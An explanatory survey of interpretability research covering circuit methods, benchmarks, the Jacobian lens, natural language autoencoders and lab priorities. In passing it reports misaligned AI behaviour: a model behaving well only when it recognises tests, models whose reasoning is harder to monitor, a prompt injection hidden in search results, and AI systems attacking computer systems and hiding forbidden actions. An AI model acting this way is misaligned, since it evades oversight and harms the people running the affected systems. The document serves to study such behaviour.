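Feature circuits are worth the effort when the intermediate steps are unknown, because a researcher can't patch a specific representation, such as one for "preeclampsia", without first suspecting that the model has it. An attribution graph suits a single puzzling output, and an SAE circuit suits a behaviour that a researcher can express as many pairs of prompts. A neuron circuit makes sense if nobody has trained a dictionary for the model, or if the existing dictionary leaves so much of the computation in its error nodes that the intermediate steps can't be traced.

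### Gradients propose, interventions confirm

Researchers combine these methods. Patching each of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 MLP neurons at a single position would take one forward pass per neuron. A gradient estimate for all of them takes three passes, and patching the 100 highest-scoring neurons takes another 100.

To look for neurons that the gradient missed, the researcher could also patch a random sample of the low-scoring ones. If 300 of them show no effect, then probably fewer than about 1 percent of the rest matter, but that could still be about 2,400 neurons. Ablating all the unselected neurons together and measuring faithfulness is therefore a more useful check.

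OpenAI used this two-stage approach to study a misaligned model. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions, each pair containing one acceptable and one harmful completion of the same prompt. They then computed how much each SAE feature contributed to the harmful completions compared with the acceptable ones, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. Judging by the words closest to them, many of these features concerned misconduct, with labels such as "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The researchers measured the causal link between each feature and the misbehaviour separately. Comparing two completions of the same prompt avoids having to invent a contrasting prompt.

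The same order works for the choice between "are" and "is". If a graph suggests that an end-of-phrase feature passes on the information that the subject is plural, the researcher can suppress that feature in the original model and check whether "is" becomes more likely.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, nearly every new method came with its own tests, which made claims of improvement hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common benchmark with fixed contrasting prompts and a private test set. It has four tasks:

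- indirect object identification (IOI), with 40,000 examples
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with about 75,000
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt, with 260
- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard ones

The benchmark's main models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. A circuit means little if the model can't do the task, so only some combinations of model and task are useful. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 92 percent right on IOI but at most 10 percent on any other task. A fifth model was trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so the benchmark can test directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the others.

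One track of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. Mueller and colleagues didn't want the result to depend on a single choice of circuit size, so they measure faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If Cₖ is the circuit containing a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that match the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer, and its ideal value is 0.

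CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose we test circuits of three sizes, with none, half and all of the edges. Method A has faithfulness 0, 1.2 and 1, because its half-size circuit leaves out parts that reduce the model's performance. Method B has 0, 1 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives A a CPR of 0.85 and B one of 0.75, so A does better, since higher is better. Treating the distances from 1 in the same way gives A a CMD of 0.35 and B one of 0.25, so B does better, since lower is better. CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything that influences "are", since some parts of the model will push towards "is".

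Both scores also give little weight to circuits small enough for people to read. Circuits with less than 10 percent of the edges cover only a tenth of the range of k, so a method could score well without finding a good small circuit.

In the original comparison, attribution methods and mask optimisation found the best circuits. Mask optimisation trains a switch for each component or edge to find out which ones the task needs. A competition based on the benchmark followed later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. It is unsurprising that combining methods helps, because the rankings from different scoring methods agree only weakly. The public leaderboard still accepts entries, so these results describe the competition as of 2025.

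The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a given variable, such as which answer option is correct. A method succeeds if changing the variable there affects the output as a simple causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions with supervision, did best. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector.

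This is a poor result for dictionaries, but it concerns variables the researcher has already named. If we know we are looking for the subject's number and can label examples, a supervised search should find it more reliably than an SAE. The test doesn't measure how often a dictionary reveals a step nobody had thought of. The circuit track mostly concerns heads and MLP blocks, so its rankings don't help much in choosing between an SAE circuit and an attribution graph.

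### How well RelP matches patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient methods with exact patching. They tested eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. For each model, they patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and calculated how closely the attribution patching and RelP estimates correlated with the measured effects.

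RelP did better than attribution patching across the models, especially on the MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching, so attribution patching scores would have been almost useless for screening these outputs. However, a few very large effects can dominate the correlation, so even 0.956 doesn't guarantee that RelP ranks the many smaller effects correctly.

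Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also built SAE feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The RelP circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients but took less computation to find. RelP is therefore a sensible first screening method for a question like the one about "are", as long as patching follows.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers often want to know what a model is representing at some point but don't need to know how it got there. Newer tools can show this without a graph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced one such tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which turns an activation into a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

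The lens needs one matrix for each layer. If h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, a small change in it shifts the final residual stream at that position and all later ones. The matrix is the average rate of this shift:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the lens skips the remaining layers and computes

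softmax(Wᵤ · norm(Jₗ h))

where Wᵤ is the model's final matrix, which produces the logits, and norm is its usual normalisation. The words with the highest scores form the list.

An attribution graph uses gradients from one prompt, while the J-lens averages gradients over many prompts to separate what an activation could generally lead the model to say from what the model does with it in one sentence. If a model answers the Dallas question in two steps, "Texas" should therefore appear in the J-lens's list at some middle layer, even though the model never writes it.

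In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to inject instructions. The lens also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Ablating these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Anthropic published outside commentaries with the work, including one in which Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

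Researchers can also intervene through the lens. If an activation has a component of 3 along one word's direction and 0.5 along another's, they can swap the two values, leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. A successful swap is evidence that the model uses the representation, but it doesn't show which earlier features produced it.

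The lens would probably be a poor tool for our sentence. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is noisy in about the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next word, which we already know is "are". When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens identifies, the model struggled with more complex reasoning but could still speak fluently and parse its input. Grammatical agreement therefore probably depends largely on activity that the lens doesn't show.

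An improved version, the J++ lens, appeared in Anthropic's preliminary updates for October 2026. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey build it by grouping similar activations, calculating a matrix for each group, and combining the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also uses relevance propagation in the backward pass, as RelP does. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

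The lens can also help label a circuit. Shone and Dunlap used it to read what individual neurons write to the residual stream and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That would make it easier to describe what the parts of a neuron circuit do.

### Translating activations into text

A list of single words can't express a thought such as "the user may be testing me". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

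‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires the text to make sense to people. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the preceding text and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

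Earlier tools, such as activation oracles, learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such labels, so they can in principle describe things nobody thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

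The team also returned to the carrot couplet with Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

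The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can contain invented details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might include a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them with other methods, including attribution graphs. Each description also covers only one layer at one position. For "The keys to the cabinet", a description might include a plural subject. This would be evidence that the information was present, but not that it caused the model to write "are".

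According to Anthropic's announcement of *natural language autoencoders*, text is more practical than attribution graphs because the graphs are complex and only trained researchers can interpret them. Reading a graph for every suspicious response would also take too long.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems. The signatories include people who developed methods for circuit research: Neel Nanda (attribution patching), Arthur Conmy (automated circuit discovery with ACDC) and János Kramár (AtP*).

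Their main reason is that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, while partial understanding has already been useful. They cite Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing a circuit, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

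Nanda and colleagues also regret spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, without knowing what level of error would be good enough. They learned more from practical tests, many of which had disappointing results. For instance, they expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering the unexpected. They advise choosing a measurable task and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

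Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey, first author of the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

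The update also gives reasons that concern the models more than the methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitoring has to rely on activations instead. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team now helps investigate why.

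Circuits are still useful in those investigations. A lens or a description can quickly suggest what a model is thinking, which is what a monitor needs to know. An investigator also wants to know which part of the context led to the decision. This requires tracing causes, at least in the few cases that justify the effort.

### The case for continuing

Neither laboratory has argued that full circuit analysis is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop pursuing them. One commenter on their post objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

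The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research takes more resources, yet the pragmatic approach judges it against less demanding methods that don't look inside the model. As a result, only work that beats those methods on a practical measure survives, even if it explains little. The post criticises NLAs because we can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts a monitor is meant to detect. This is a fair objection to relying on descriptions alone, though Anthropic's audits checked important ones by other means.

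Cammarata is the most optimistic about circuits. He thinks AI agents can now run the necessary experiments at a scale people never could. He describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and says versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are broadly readable too. If language models turn out to be similar, a full analysis could take much less work, but a vision model is a much easier case.

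The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.
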